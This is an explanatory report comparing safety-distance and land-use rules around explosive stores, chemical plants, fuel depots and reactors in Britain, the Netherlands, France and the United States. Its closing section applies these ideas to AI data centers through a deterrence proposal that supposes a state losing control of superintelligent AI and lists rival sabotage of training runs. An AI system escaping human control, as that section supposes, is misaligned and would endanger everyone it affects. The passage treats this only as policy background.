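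The operator can also change the input. Turning the formula around gives the weight allowed at a given distance:

**W = (D ÷ K)³**

If someone builds a house 1,500 feet from a store of 100,000 pounds of explosive, which requires a distance of 1,857 feet, the operator can comply by cutting the store to about 52,700 pounds. Shortening the distance by about a fifth cuts the permitted quantity by nearly half, but the operator can truck out the excess in days.

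The same flexibility makes the rule easy to break, because an operator can add explosive as quickly as it can remove it. Lake Denmark's magazines held too much explosive by 1926, though they had not moved closer to anyone. An approved site plan limits the danger only if someone keeps checking how much explosive the building holds.

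## Chemical plants: zones set by the chance of serious harm

An inspector can add up the explosive in a magazine, but a chemical plant can fail in dozens of ways, and the wind determines who breathes the toxic release. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) therefore bases its zones around most toxic sites on the estimated chance of serious harm at each location. HSE provides the map and advice, and local councils decide what developers may build.

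British factory inspectors warned in 1967 that large chemical plants could cause disasters, and councils began consulting the inspectors in 1972. Two years later an explosion at the Flixborough chemical works killed 28 workers. The government then set up an expert committee, whose principles HSE still follows.

### From a tank to three zones

A company that wants to keep more than a set quantity of a dangerous chemical needs a hazardous substances consent, usually from the local council. The consent states the largest quantity the site may hold. HSE assumes that quantity when it calculates the zones, because the company could fill its tanks at any time. HSE advises on 60 to 80 consent applications a year, according to Parallel Parliament's *Hazardous Substances*.

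HSE's assessors pick a representative set of accidents, estimate how often each would happen, and use local weather records to work out where the chemical would spread. They calculate the yearly chance that a typical resident at each spot would receive a "dangerous dose" or worse. A dangerous dose causes severe distress to everyone exposed, leaves a substantial number needing medical attention and some needing hospital treatment, and kills about 1 per cent. The definition covers toxic gas, heat and blast.

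Three contours on the map mark where the yearly chance of serious harm is 10, 1 and 0.3 in a million. The inner zone lies within the first contour, the middle zone between the first and second, and the outer zone between the second and third. Councils must consult HSE about certain developments in any of the three zones.

To illustrate the sum, suppose a chlorine plant has three possible accidents, the wind is equally likely to blow in any direction, and each cloud covers a tenth of the circle around the plant.

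| Accident | Chance per year | How far a dangerous dose reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Small leak | 100 in a million | 300 meters |
| Broken pipe | 20 in a million | 700 meters |
| Burst tank | 5 in a million | 1,500 meters |

All three accidents can reach a house 200 meters away, so its yearly risk is a tenth of 125 in a million, or 12.5 in a million, which puts it in the inner zone. At 500 meters, only the pipe and tank accidents can reach a house, and the risk of 2.5 in a million falls in the middle zone. At 1,000 meters, only the tank accident can, and the risk of 0.5 in a million falls in the outer zone.

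If better valves halved the chance of a small leak, the risk at 200 meters would drop to 7.5 in a million and the inner zone would disappear. The outer zone is even more sensitive, and exists only because the assessors estimate that the tank will burst once in 200,000 years. If they estimated once in 400,000 years, the risk at 1,000 meters would be 0.25 in a million, and the distance within which councils must consult HSE would shrink from 1,500 meters to 700.

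HSE counts only the risk that remains after the operator has taken every reasonably practicable precaution. In practice this gives little credit for good management. The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board's *Recommendations on land use planning and the control of societal risk* (2008), written after an explosion at an English fuel depot, criticized the zones for taking little account of standards at the actual site and for not reflecting what the tanks actually held. Under one arrangement, operators had been able to obtain consent for up to twice their average stock, and a consent could remain in force after the business that requested it had closed.

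### Why HSE counts injuries as well as deaths

In 1989 HSE gave two reasons for basing its zones on a dangerous dose rather than on the risk of death, which most countries use. The first was that people also care about serious injuries. The second was that the same cloud of chlorine might kill someone with weak lungs while a healthy neighbor recovers, so a single figure for the chance of death can't describe everyone's risk.

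The drawback is that a dangerous dose "or worse" covers very different outcomes. If everyone exposed received exactly the dangerous dose, about 1 per cent would die, and the yearly risk of death at the edge of the inner zone would be 0.1 in a million. If every exposure were fatal, it would be 10 in a million. Two sites with identical zones could therefore differ a hundredfold in their neighbors' risk of death.

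The Buncefield board thought the difference between the risk of a dangerous dose and the risk of death mattered most when comparing toxic and flammable sites, because people caught in a fire or explosion are more likely to die than to suffer lesser harm. It recommended switching to the risk of death, which would also let HSE add up the risks from different parts of a refinery and compare them with everyday dangers. HSE's method, last revised in April 2025, still uses the dangerous dose.

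### How HSE turns a zone into advice

HSE gives each proposed development a sensitivity level from 1 to 4, based on who would be there, how many people there would be, and how hard it would be to move them in an emergency. The level and the zone together determine HSE's advice.

| Sensitivity level | Examples | Inner zone | Middle zone | Outer zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small workplaces; one or two homes | Not against | Not against | Not against |
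| 2 | Up to 30 homes; larger workplaces | Against | Not against | Not against |
| 3 | More than 30 homes; most schools | Against | Against | Not against |
| 4 | Large schools and hospitals; big stadiums | Against | Against | Against |

Suppose a developer wants to build a primary school and a small warehouse in the middle zone. The warehouse has two floors and 40 workers, below the limits of three occupied floors and 100 people in a building, so it is at level 1. HSE reasons that its occupants are fit adults whom managers can easily organize in an emergency, and would not advise against the warehouse even in the inner zone.

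The school is at level 3 because children are more vulnerable and harder to evacuate, so HSE advises against it. If the school site covers more than 1.4 hectares (about 3.5 acres), the school moves up to level 4, and HSE would advise against it in the outer zone as well. If the developer puts both buildings in one application, the school's result applies to the whole proposal, so the developer would do better to leave the school out.

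In the middle zone, HSE would not object to 30 houses but would object to 31. It would also object to a block of three or more flats if the density exceeded 40 homes per hectare. A site that crosses a boundary normally counts as part of the zone nearer the hazard. It counts as part of the farther zone if less than a tenth of its area is on the near side, or if the near side contains only parking, gardens or similar open land. The school could therefore stand in the outer zone with its car park in the middle one.

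HSE treats an extension of up to 10 per cent as one level less sensitive, so a level 3 school with 400 pupils in the middle zone could add places for 40 more.

The matrix partly accounts for societal risk by giving bigger developments higher levels, but it is applied to each proposal separately. HSE would advise against a single estate of 300 homes in the middle zone, while ten separate estates of 30 could each pass. HSE's online tool can't account for a site's history. Government guidance in England tells councils to look out for developers splitting a large scheme into small applications, and to consult HSE when they find this happening.

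HSE will advise against new homes even when existing homes are closer to the plant, because it aims to keep the number of people at risk from growing. According to the Buncefield board, this makes HSE look too strict about new homes and too relaxed about existing ones. HSE cannot object to a risk that already exists, so it relies on safety measures at the plant and evacuation plans to protect current residents.

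### What happens when a council disagrees

HSE's advice does not bind the council, which may decide that the need for houses outweighs the risk. HSE's *About land use planning* explains that Britain is small and crowded, and that its remaining empty land is often too remote for industry to be profitable or too environmentally valuable to build on. Safety is therefore one of several considerations, although councils should give it great weight.

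HSE advises against fewer than 300 of the roughly 3,000 proposals that councils submit through the online tool each year. The system probably stops more projects than this suggests, because developers can check for free whether a site is in a zone and may drop unsuitable sites before applying.

HSE gives no figure for how often councils override its advice. Its case records go back to 2000, and the information it lists for them includes its own reply but not the council's final decision. An outside review in 2000 found that planning inspectors largely upheld HSE's policies when developers appealed.

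A council in England or Wales that intends to approve a development against HSE's advice should give HSE 21 days to respond. HSE can then ask ministers to take over the decision, but only does so in cases of exceptional concern, which often include substantial housing in an inner zone. It normally drops the matter once it is satisfied that the council understands the danger. One council was prepared to approve a school in a middle zone, and the dispute ended when the developer applied for a smaller school farther away.

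The procedure fails if the council doesn't follow it. Local Government Lawyer describes a case from Wolverhampton, where the council approved four blocks with 668 student bedrooms 95 meters from a store of liquefied petroleum gas. The online tool had produced a letter advising against the project, but the council went ahead without consulting HSE further, seeking its own safety advice, or telling HSE beforehand. In 2010 HSE won in the Court of Appeal over the council's failure to consider revoking the permission.

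Councils that follow the advice can expect support from the courts. Estates Gazette reports that a court dismissed a landowner's challenge to the refusal of 96 homes beside a hazardous site in Dartford. Another court had ruled in 1999 that councils should give great weight to technical advice from bodies like HSE, though they need not follow it.

Leaving the decision to councils makes sense insofar as HSE knows the risk but not how badly a town needs homes or a new school. The Buncefield board, which criticized much of the system, agreed that councils should decide. But the benefits of a housing estate come at once, while an accident will probably never happen during a councillor's career. The people who will live there have no say in the decision, since nobody yet knows who they are.

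### Fuel depots and the Buncefield explosion

HSE did not use risk contours for most flammable substances. In 2008 about 650 sites, most storing petrol, liquefied gas or other flammable materials, still had zones based on a single worst event, such as a fire after a tank collapsed. HSE had moved to risk calculations for toxic substances in the early 1980s, after criticism at a public inquiry. Flammable substances are harder to analyze because a leak may burn as a pool or a jet, flash through the air or explode, and assessors have little evidence of how likely each is.

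HSE based the zones around the Buncefield depot, north of London, on the consequences of a reference event. In that event, the largest petrol tank failed suddenly and a fire spread beyond the wall built around it to catch spills. HSE first set the consultation distance at 250 meters, then cut it to 190 in 1996 and 185 in 2001. The inner zone ended at 120 meters and the middle zone at 135.

On Sunday, December 11, 2005, a petrol tank at a fuel depot overflowed, and the vapor formed a large cloud and exploded. The blast severely damaged nearby homes and businesses and cut off half of Heathrow airport's fuel supply, but nobody died. Neither the industry nor the regulator had considered such an explosion credible at a fuel depot, so no zone allowed for it.

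HSE then extended the consultation distance around similar depots to cover the area damaged at Buncefield. Its researchers worked with an inner zone of 250 meters and recommended an extra zone covering the first 150 meters, where HSE would advise against every normally occupied building. HSE adopted the extra zone. The matrix in HSE's *Land use planning advice around large scale petrol storage sites* shows that HSE would advise against a small warehouse there, although one is acceptable in any ordinary inner zone.

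The Buncefield board wanted HSE to base zones on risk calculations instead of single worst events. It argued that the choice of event was somewhat arbitrary, that the resulting zones could restrict land more than necessary, and that nobody could compare the level of protection between sites. *Illustrative model of a risk based land use planning system* (2008), which the board commissioned from the engineering consultancy DNV, also concluded that mixing the two methods led to inconsistent advice.

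But a risk calculation made in 2004 would probably have missed the Buncefield explosion too, because it would have counted only the accidents on its list. Both methods depend on someone identifying the right accident beforehand, although a consequence-based zone may still be large enough if the chosen event reaches as far as the overlooked one. At Buncefield, the explosion reached farther than the chosen event.

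### One depot, three answers

DNV also made a rare direct comparison by analyzing part of the Buncefield depot in several ways. It included pool fires, flash fires and explosions, and used industry data to estimate the chance that a tank would overflow. It treated a blast of about 2 psi as a dangerous dose for most people, and about 1 psi for vulnerable people.

The contours for dangerous blast exposure marked chances of 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million per year. For most people, the outermost contour was closer to the depot than the consultation distance that HSE had adopted after the explosion. When DNV calculated the risk of death from all the accidents together, the 1 in 10 million contour was at about HSE's distance. When DNV applied the Dutch government's method to the same site, the contours were smaller and lay well inside HSE's distance.

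The tanks and the neighbors were the same each time, so the differences came from the methods. DNV listed large uncertainties in its figures, including how often tanks overflow, how far vapor drifts in light winds, and how likely it is to ignite and explode. Nobody outside the firm had reviewed the work. The comparison can't show which distance was right, but it shows that a limit such as 1 in a million defines a distance only when the regulator also specifies the method and the data.

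### The Dutch limits

The Netherlands deals with this problem by prescribing how the risk is calculated. As of 2008, companies had to take failure rates from a common reference book and run them through a single computer program, which the government imposed after experts disagreed. Two plants with the same design would get the same contours, but one mistaken failure rate would distort the zone around every plant that uses it.

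The Dutch limit on individual risk was binding. Authorities could not allow new homes where the yearly risk of death from the plant exceeded 1 in a million, and they allowed no new buildings where it exceeded 1 in 100,000. British advice is looser in form, and HSE doesn't object to one or two new homes in its inner zone or to 30 in its middle zone.

The figures are hard to compare because the Dutch count deaths and the British count dangerous doses. If both used the same accidents and failure rates, the risk of death at the British 1-in-a-million line would be at most about 1 in a million, and usually less, since a dangerous dose does not always kill. The Dutch line would therefore lie at or inside the British one, in the inner or middle zone.

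The Dutch limited societal risk by drawing a line on the graph of a plant's societal-risk curve. The allowed frequency of accidents falls with the square of the number of deaths. If the limit allows accidents with ten or more deaths once in 100,000 years, it allows those with a hundred or more only once in 10 million years.

At first no plant's curve was allowed to cross the line. This caused problems, so the government turned the limit into a guideline. Local authorities, fire services and others then had to discuss development plans together, and if the curve crossed the line, they had to record and justify the reasons.

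A binding limit on societal risk is awkward because each new building uses up part of it. The first estates are approved, and the last developer is refused for a scheme no worse than the earlier ones. Consultants working for the Dutch government showed this on a map, with areas where societal risk was already high in orange and areas with room for growth in green.

Britain also has a figure for societal risk. HSE regards the risk from a single site as intolerable if the yearly chance of an accident killing 50 or more people is above 1 in 5,000. It derived this from the risk accepted at Canvey Island, a cluster of fuel and chemical sites on the Thames. In 2008 ministers agreed that HSE should include societal risk in its planning advice. But in the method as revised in April 2025, the matrix still depended on the zone and the proposed development, not on how many people already lived nearby.

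The Buncefield board also suggested handling growth around a plant by letting developers pay for better safeguards at the plant, to offset the risk they added. The board saw that this could stall, because each developer would prefer to wait for another to pay for an expensive safeguard and then build without contributing.

### The European rule without a number

The European Union's Seveso III Directive of 2012 is named after the Italian town where a chemical plant released a toxic cloud in 1976. Article 13 requires planning authorities to take account of the long-term need to keep appropriate safety distances between hazardous plants and new homes, public buildings, recreational areas and, as far as possible, major transport routes. Britain kept this policy after leaving the EU.

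The directive doesn't specify an appropriate distance in meters or an acceptable level of risk. European Commission guidance noted that an earlier version already used the term "appropriate distances", and each country decided what that meant. Christou, Gyenes and Struckl (2011) grouped these interpretations into four approaches in *Risk assessment in support to land-use planning in Europe*.

| Approach | How it sets the distance | Countries using it |
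|---|---|---|
| Fixed distances | By type of substance, assuming the best available safety technology | Germany |
| Consequence-based | From the reach of the worst credible accident | France before 2003 |
| Risk-based | From the calculated chance of harm | Netherlands, Britain, Catalonia |
| Semi-quantitative | From broad bands of likelihood and severity | Italy, France after 2003 |

Germany aims to prevent accidents from having serious effects outside the plant's fence, and its fixed distances are an extra precaution. The older French method used two rings. Authorities allowed no urban development in the inner ring, where an accident could kill, and kept sensitive groups and denser housing out of the outer ring, where it could cause irreversible injury.

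France changed its method by law in 2003, two years after an explosion at a fertilizer plant in Toulouse killed 30 people. The new method places each accident in a band of likelihood, because it is easier to defend a claim that an accident happens between once in 100,000 years and once in a million years than an exact figure. Uncertainty still matters near the edge of a band, where a small change in the estimate can move an accident into the next one.

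Countries also disagree about whether a company can build closer to homes by making its plant safer. Christou and colleagues describe some countries that relax the restrictions when an operator installs extra protection, and others that won't accept failure rates below the standard published ones. The stricter approach avoids relying on equipment that the company might later neglect, since a council can't easily remove houses when maintenance declines.

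After the Toulouse explosion, a conference in Lille looked at why neighboring countries reached such different decisions. It concluded that it was too early for common limits on risk, and recommended starting with common accident scenarios and failure data. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, then coordinated work on a shared database.

A single European distance would have put residents on both sides of a border under the same rules, but it would have been too short for some plants and too long for others. Common data would remove unintended differences between countries while leaving each government free to choose how much risk to accept. But better data can also unsettle earlier decisions, because a change in thresholds, software or failure rates can move a zone boundary even when nothing has changed at the plant. One question in *Benchmark of European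 practices for land-use planning around Seveso establishments* (Salvi, Caillard and colleagues, 2022), a comparison commissioned by the authorities of Wallonia, Belgium, was how countries revise their planning documents after such changes.

### The American calculation without a buffer

The US Environmental Protection Agency's Risk Management Program, which dates from the 1990s, requires a site with more than a threshold quantity of a listed toxic or flammable chemical to calculate how far serious harm could reach if its largest vessel or pipe lost its contents. The United States does not require companies to keep that area clear of people.

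The agency sets cautious assumptions for this worst case. A toxic gas is assumed to escape within ten minutes into stable air, with a wind of only 1.5 meters per second. For an exploding cloud of flammable vapor, the distance extends to where the blast pressure falls to 1 psi. Companies may count passive protection, such as a wall around a tank, but not sprays, alarms or valves that need power or a person to operate. Reactor applicants, by contrast, could shorten their distances by counting sprays and filters.

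The company then draws a circle with that radius, estimates how many people live inside it, and notes whether it contains schools or hospitals. The company must also plan for emergencies and run a program to prevent accidents. But neither the size of the circle nor the number of people in it determines whether the plant may operate there.

In March 2024 the agency tightened the program. Some refineries and chemical plants would have to study safer alternatives to their current chemicals and processes, and sites that had an accident would need an independent audit. A year later, under a new administration, the agency said it would reconsider the changes. Neither step involved a minimum distance from homes.

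A local government that wants to keep houses out of a worst-case circle has to use its own zoning powers, and some places, such as Lowndes County, Alabama, have no zoning.

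## What keeps people from moving in after the plant is built

A regulator approves a site once, but people can keep moving in nearby for as long as the plant runs. Planners call this encroachment. If the NRC approved a reactor site with 500 people per square mile around it, and that population grew by 2 per cent a year, the density would reach about 1,640 after 60 years.

Populations near some American reactors have grown much faster. According to *Populations Around US Nuke Plants Soar*, a summary from the Society of Environmental Journalists, a 2011 Associated Press investigation found that populations near the plants had grown as much as four and a half times since 1980, or about 5 per cent a year at the fastest-growing site. The plants were also running at higher power. In the 1962 method, 20 per cent more power lengthens the required distances by about 13 per cent, so the calculated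 distances were growing along with the nearby populations.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does not reconsider whether a site is acceptable when the population around it grows, even when it renews a license. According to the NRC's *Generic Environmental Impact Statement for License Renewal of Nuclear Plants*, neither the Atomic Energy Act nor the agency's regulations limit how many times a license can be renewed. In July 2026, the NRC proposed making each renewal last longer.

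The NRC does consider land use when it renews a license. The standard findings in its *Appendix B to Subpart A* cover the plant's effect on the surrounding land, which the agency rates as small, but don't address how a growing town changes the number of people at risk.

This policy protects operators from a cost they did not cause. If new houses could close a reactor, a developer could destroy a multibillion-dollar investment by building a subdivision. But an accident would harm newcomers as badly as earlier residents, and some newcomers will be children or tenants who never made a decision about the plant. Exempting older plants from new limits therefore determines who bears the financial loss but does not reduce the danger.

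### Owning the land

An operator that owns the land can refuse to let anyone live there without the cooperation of the local council. The exclusion area around a reactor works this way. Ownership is the most reliable way to keep people out, but its cost rises with the square of the distance. A circle with a radius of 1 mile covers about 2,000 acres, and one with a radius of 5 miles covers about 50,000.

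Operators control only the land closest to the plant. In the much wider low population zone around a reactor, other people decide what to build.

### Buying the right to build

An easement costs less than buying the land. The owner keeps the land and can go on farming it, but gives up the right to develop it, usually for money, and the restriction binds later owners too. In 2002 Congress allowed the American military to share the cost of such agreements with states, local governments and private organizations.

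According to the Department of War's *2026 REPI Report to Congress*, the department spent about $1.69 billion on this program between fiscal years 2003 and 2025, and its partners contributed another $1.48 billion. Together they protected, managed or improved 1.44 million acres at 141 locations, at an average cost of about $2,200 per acre, though the cost varies widely between bases.

| Base | Acres secured | Program and partner money | Cost per acre |
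|---|---|---|---|
| White Sands Missile Range, New Mexico | 373,500 | $48 million | $130 |
| Fort Indiantown Gap, Pennsylvania | 13,000 | $37 million | $2,800 |
| Kings Bay submarine base, Georgia | 27,000 | $89 million | $3,300 |

Most of the White Sands land came from a single ranch. The Association of Defense Communities (2025) reports that the Army and a land conservancy acquired easements on 315,709 acres there in 2022, the largest acquisition in the program's history. The ranch accounts for more than a fifth of the program's total acreage.

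An easement is cheap in the desert because the owner gives up little by promising not to build. It is most expensive near a growing city, where the restriction is most needed, because the owner can lose a lot of money by making the same promise.

At the program's average price, easements over a whole circle would cost about $18 million for a 2-mile radius and $111 million for a 5-mile radius. For the 20-mile radius in the NRC's density test, they would cost about $1.8 billion, more than the department itself spent at all 141 locations in 23 years.

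Easements also depend on willing owners. One owner who refuses can leave a gap large enough for a housing estate, and an easement on a field doesn't remove the houses beside it. The program's funding also varies. Congress gave it $200 million in 2024 and $158 million in 2025, and the number of locations receiving funds fell from 89 to 60.

The program is mainly meant to protect military activities from interference by neighbors. At Fort Indiantown Gap, a center for helicopter training, the Department of War lists wind turbines, tall structures, noise complaints and light pollution among the threats. The easements keep people away from the base, but the number of acres they cover doesn't measure how much they improve anyone's safety.

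### Zoning and the explosion in West, Texas

A local government can use zoning to keep houses away from a plant without buying the land, but it also gains from growth. If 200 new homes would each bring in $3,000 a year in local taxes, a council that refuses them gives up $600,000 a year. A neighboring town may then approve the same homes just across the boundary, where they are no safer.

The city of West, Texas, expanded to the fence of a fertilizer store. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigates chemical accidents, describes the history in *West Fertilizer Company Fire and Explosion* (2016). When the store opened in 1962, it stood beside a railroad among open fields outside the city, with one house about 250 feet beyond the property line. The city adopted its first zoning rules in 1967 and spread north over the following decades. The new streets and pipes made the land near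 the store more attractive to developers.

By 2013 the nearest home was 287 feet from the store, according to a CSB presentation. An apartment complex was 454 feet away, an intermediate school 552 feet, a nursing home 629 feet and the high school 1,157 feet.

On April 17, 2013, a fire set off about thirty tons of the store's ammonium nitrate, a fertilizer that can detonate. The explosion killed 12 emergency responders and 3 members of the public and injured more than 260 people. It badly damaged 142 houses, the nursing home, the apartments and two schools, according to the Center for Public Integrity. The schools were empty because the explosion happened at about 7:51 p.m.

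The military's formula would require about 1,570 feet between thirty tons of high explosive and any house. If each pound of fertilizer counted as half a pound of explosive, the distance would still be about 1,240 feet. The apartments, the nursing home and both schools were closer than that.

The military's rules did not apply to a private fertilizer store, and the civilian rules that might have covered it all had gaps. ATF, which enforces safety distances for civilian explosives, does not class this grade of ammonium nitrate as an explosive on its own. The Environmental Protection Agency also leaves it off the list of chemicals for which companies must calculate a worst-case accident. The federal housing department's safety distances apply only to projects it helps fund, and its list of hazards omits the fertilizer too.

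Texas had no siting rule either. The state leaves zoning to its cities, and counties can zone only a few specified areas. In the city of West, the part of the property that held the fertilizer was outside the city limits, so the council had no authority over it. Texas law also prevents cities from using new zoning rules to remove certain existing hazards.

The city could still have kept homes away from the store, but it zoned all the land inside its limits as residential, except for commercial properties in use before 1987. CSB found that residents hardly noticed the store. They knew that its ammonia tanks might leak but were not very worried, and they did not know about the danger of an explosion. Britain's duty to consult HSE deals with the problem of councils making planning decisions without knowing about a hazard.

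The explosion did not lead to a general buffer rule. In January 2016, 83 per cent of the 40 Texas sites storing this fertilizer were still within a quarter mile of a home, according to the Texas Tribune (2016). The safety board urged all levels of government to consider land-use rules, but it cannot enforce its recommendations.

The board also acknowledged that cities do not act because they have few resources and must weigh safety against the needs of the farmers and businesses that depend on such plants. Once a town has grown up around a plant, creating a buffer would mean removing either the plant or the homes.

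### Buying out people who already live there

France's 2003 law, passed after the explosion at the AZF plant in Toulouse, was also meant to correct old planning mistakes. It required a technological risk prevention plan for each of the most hazardous sites then in operation. Under these plans, the authorities can restrict new building, require people to strengthen their homes, and buy properties where an accident could kill the occupants.

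The authorities should have approved every plan by 2008, but by January 2010 they had approved only 28 of 421, according to *Question écrite n° 85329* by Gerin, a member of the French parliament. The 421 plans covered 670 industrial plants. The industrial safety institute Icsi (2011) counted 101 approvals in May 2011.

In July 2023, 378 plans were in force, covering 800 municipalities, and only one still awaited approval. The authorities had abandoned or repealed 21 others. These are environment ministry figures, cited in *Après vingt ans de PPRT* (2023), a review by AMARIS, an association of municipalities near hazardous sites.

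| Measure for private homes | Homes covered | Completed by July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory purchase | 100 | 81 (81 per cent) |
| Purchase if the owner asks | 262 | 145 (55 per cent) |
| Strengthening against blast or gas | 15,689 | 3,913 (25 per cent) |

The second row covers owners who may either require the local authority to buy their home or stay and strengthen it. The Journal officiel's *Ordonnance n° 2015-1324* (2015) reserves this choice for places where a fast-developing accident would be a grave danger to life. Owners have seven years to decide, after which the authority no longer has to buy, although the danger remains. Nearly 150 homes were still in the most dangerous zones in 2023.

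The purchases were expected to cost €380 million, an average of more than €600,000 for each of the roughly 600 homes and businesses. The authorities had spent about 30 per cent of the total. The national government, the plant operators and local governments usually paid a third each. Risques-Infos' *PPRT, les collectivités à l'heure du premier bilan* (2023) reports that 60 per cent of the measures for business properties had not been carried out.

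Strengthening a home is much cheaper than buying it. Owners may have to install shatterproof glass or prepare a sealed room as a refuge from toxic gas. The rules cap the required work at €20,000 per home or 10 per cent of its value, so strengthening all 15,689 homes would cost at most about €314 million, less than buying 600 properties.

Grants and a tax credit covered 90 per cent of the cost of protecting homes, yet three-quarters of the homes, where about 30,000 people lived, remained unprotected. AMARIS blames the complicated funding, among other things. Owners had to pay for the work first and then wait, sometimes until the following year, for a tax credit of up to €8,000. Poorer households could not afford to do this. Many owners also found the technical requirements impossible to understand.

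The most successful measures were those taken at the plants. The state could require extra safety equipment, and share the cost with operators and local governments, if the equipment would spare people from compulsory purchase and cost less than buying their homes. Operators under 24 plans were to install about €364 million of this equipment, and 94 per cent of the work was complete. An operator has engineers and can follow a regulator's order, while thousands of households each have to find a builder and pay for the work.

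The association represents municipalities that want more money from the state, and its own survey covered only about a tenth of the plans, but the completion figures come from the ministry. Purchases went well in some places. The regional environment office, DREAL Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes (2024), reports that authorities in the Rhône department around Lyon had bought all 15 homes due for compulsory purchase and all 49 whose owners could ask to be bought out. The state had committed €37.7 million there. Risques-Infos reports that progress was greatest where the state provided money and staff.

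The French plans are stricter on new buildings than British advice because they override local zoning. A council can't approve a housing estate that the plan forbids, even if it wants the tax revenue.

Such firm restrictions can stay in force after the facts that justified them have changed. The law does not require regular revision, and municipalities told the association that the state blocks most requests for changes. One said the local plant had changed its processes since the 2010 studies on which the whole plan depended. Another complained that residents could not add a bedroom, although the plant could add a storage tank.

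Freezing the plans makes some sense, because every revision gives developers and councils a chance to argue for smaller zones. But if the plant becomes more dangerous, people living just outside the old boundary can go unprotected.

Municipalities have to demolish the buildings on the purchased land, keep squatters out and pay property tax. They can do little with the land because it is too dangerous for homes, and often only the company that causes the hazard can use it.

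### Planning to evacuate instead

An evacuation plan lets people live near a plant and leave only if something goes wrong. For large American reactors, the emergency planning zone generally extends about 10 miles, and the authorities must prepare to evacuate or shelter the public within it. The plan costs far less than keeping those roughly 314 square miles empty, but evacuation takes longer as the population grows.

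Suppose 157,000 people live within 10 miles of a reactor, the number the NRC's density guideline allows. With 2.5 people in each car, they need about 63,000 cars. If the roads out can carry 6,000 cars an hour, evacuation takes about ten and a half hours. If the population grows to four and a half times that size and nobody builds new roads, evacuation takes about 47 hours.

A plan can therefore fail without anyone breaking a rule. According to SEJ, the Associated Press investigation found that some estimates of evacuation times had not changed in decades, despite population growth around the plants. A longer estimate is unwelcome both to an operator and to a local government that wants to keep approving houses.

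Whether evacuation can replace distance also depends on how quickly the accident develops. In the 1962 reactor calculation, the release lasts for weeks, so people who leave within hours avoid most of the dose. In West, Texas, a witness photographed the fire at 7:42 p.m., nine minutes before the explosion. No plan could have emptied the apartments, a nursing home and the surrounding streets in that time.

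Evacuation also depends on people who don't work for the operator. Police have to direct traffic, bus drivers have to drive toward the plant to collect children, and nursing homes need somewhere to take their patients. The operator can pay for sirens and training, but it can't guarantee that all the police and drivers will come.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's July 2026 proposal would also make its emergency planning rules less prescriptive and tie them more closely to each reactor's risk. This is reasonable for a small reactor that could release little radioactive material. But if the change allows smaller planning zones and the estimated release is too low, people could move in close to the reactor with no evacuation plan.

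## What harm a siting rule for AI data centers would guard against

Reactors, munitions stores and chemical plants endanger their neighbors mainly because of what they contain. A regulator can start from the iodine in the core or the chlorine in the tank and work out how far it could spread. A data center contains mostly computers, cooling equipment and backup power, so a siting rule for data centers has to be based on some event other than a release of hazardous contents. The main proposal for building them in remote places is based on the possibility of an attack by a rival state.

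### Deterrence by sabotage

The proposal comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI models. The paper is about superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, and what other states would do if one state tried to build it first.

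That state would put every country in danger if it lost control of its AI, and could threaten its rivals' survival if it kept control. The rivals would have a reason to stop the project either way. Hendrycks and colleagues think the rivals could do so fairly easily, and call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

Hendrycks and colleagues list the possible attacks in order of escalation. The first is spying, followed by covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run, and then open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants. Next are missiles or bombs against data centers or the plants that power them, and finally wider hostilities. They think physical attacks are "likely unnecessary", but they want to keep civilians out of the way if one happens. They recommend putting large AI data centers far from large cities, as the superpowers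 did with missile silos and command posts during the Cold War, but they don't say how far.

Building AI data centers far from cities would mostly protect residents from bombs and missiles aimed at the data centers. A corrupted training run does not hurt people nearby, wherever the data center is, and a cyberattack on a power plant can black out a city a hundred miles away. In a wider conflict, the attacker may threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.

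Reactor regulators could accept stronger buildings in place of distance. Hendrycks and colleagues mostly rule this out for data centers. They say nobody can currently defend an above-ground data center against hypersonic missiles, and an underground one would take three to five times as long to build and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. They also want states to agree not to fortify their data centers, because a project that rivals could not sabotage would undermine deterrence. If the building has to stay vulnerable, distance is the main protection left for the people around it.

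One objection to remote sites is that an attacker who expects few civilian deaths might be more willing to strike. A government that reasons this way might prefer to put its most valuable data center in a city.

Another objection is that a rival might see a remote site as a threat. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves criticize the idea of a government AI project in a desert compound, partly because satellites could easily spot it and rivals would be alarmed. A large isolated data center that only trains models might look much like such a project, while one beside a city that runs ordinary consumer services might not. Hendrycks and colleagues propose inspections so that states can tell the two apart. A remote site would then depend on inspections to avoid provoking an attack, even though its location is meant to make an attack less deadly.

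### The attacks of 2026

On March 1, 2026, at the start of the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone damaged a third Amazon data center, in Bahrain, when it came down nearby. According to *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* in Tom's Hardware, the Uptime Institute, which studies data center reliability, called this the first confirmed military attack on a very large cloud company.

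Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water used to fight the fires did further damage. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry's vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) reported no deaths or injuries at the sites and did not give the distance to the nearest homes.

Most of the known harm to people came through the services they used. Three large banks in the Emirates, two payments firms and a ride-hailing and delivery company reported disruptions. Amazon divides each region into at least three groups of data centers, called availability zones, so that the others can take over if one fails. But the drones disabled two of the three zones in the Emirates at once.

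In September 2026 Amazon said it could not restart several sites in Bahrain and one in the Emirates, according to Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026). Customers who had kept data only in Bahrain lost it. Most customers in the Emirates had been able to resume work in other regions, using backups or data that was still accessible.

The loss of that data depended on the distance between data centers, and moving the buildings farther from homes would not have prevented it. Amazon keeps the zones of a region within about 60 miles of each other so that data can pass quickly between them, which is close enough for one attacker to reach several in a day. A rule meant to protect customers would set a minimum distance between copies of their data.

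Ukraine's drone attacks on three Yandex data centers in October 2026 suggest that the Gulf strikes were not an isolated case. Both campaigns took place in wars that had already started, and neither was an attempt to stop a rival from building superintelligence. The attackers used drones, which carry far less explosive than a large bomb.

### How far each event reaches

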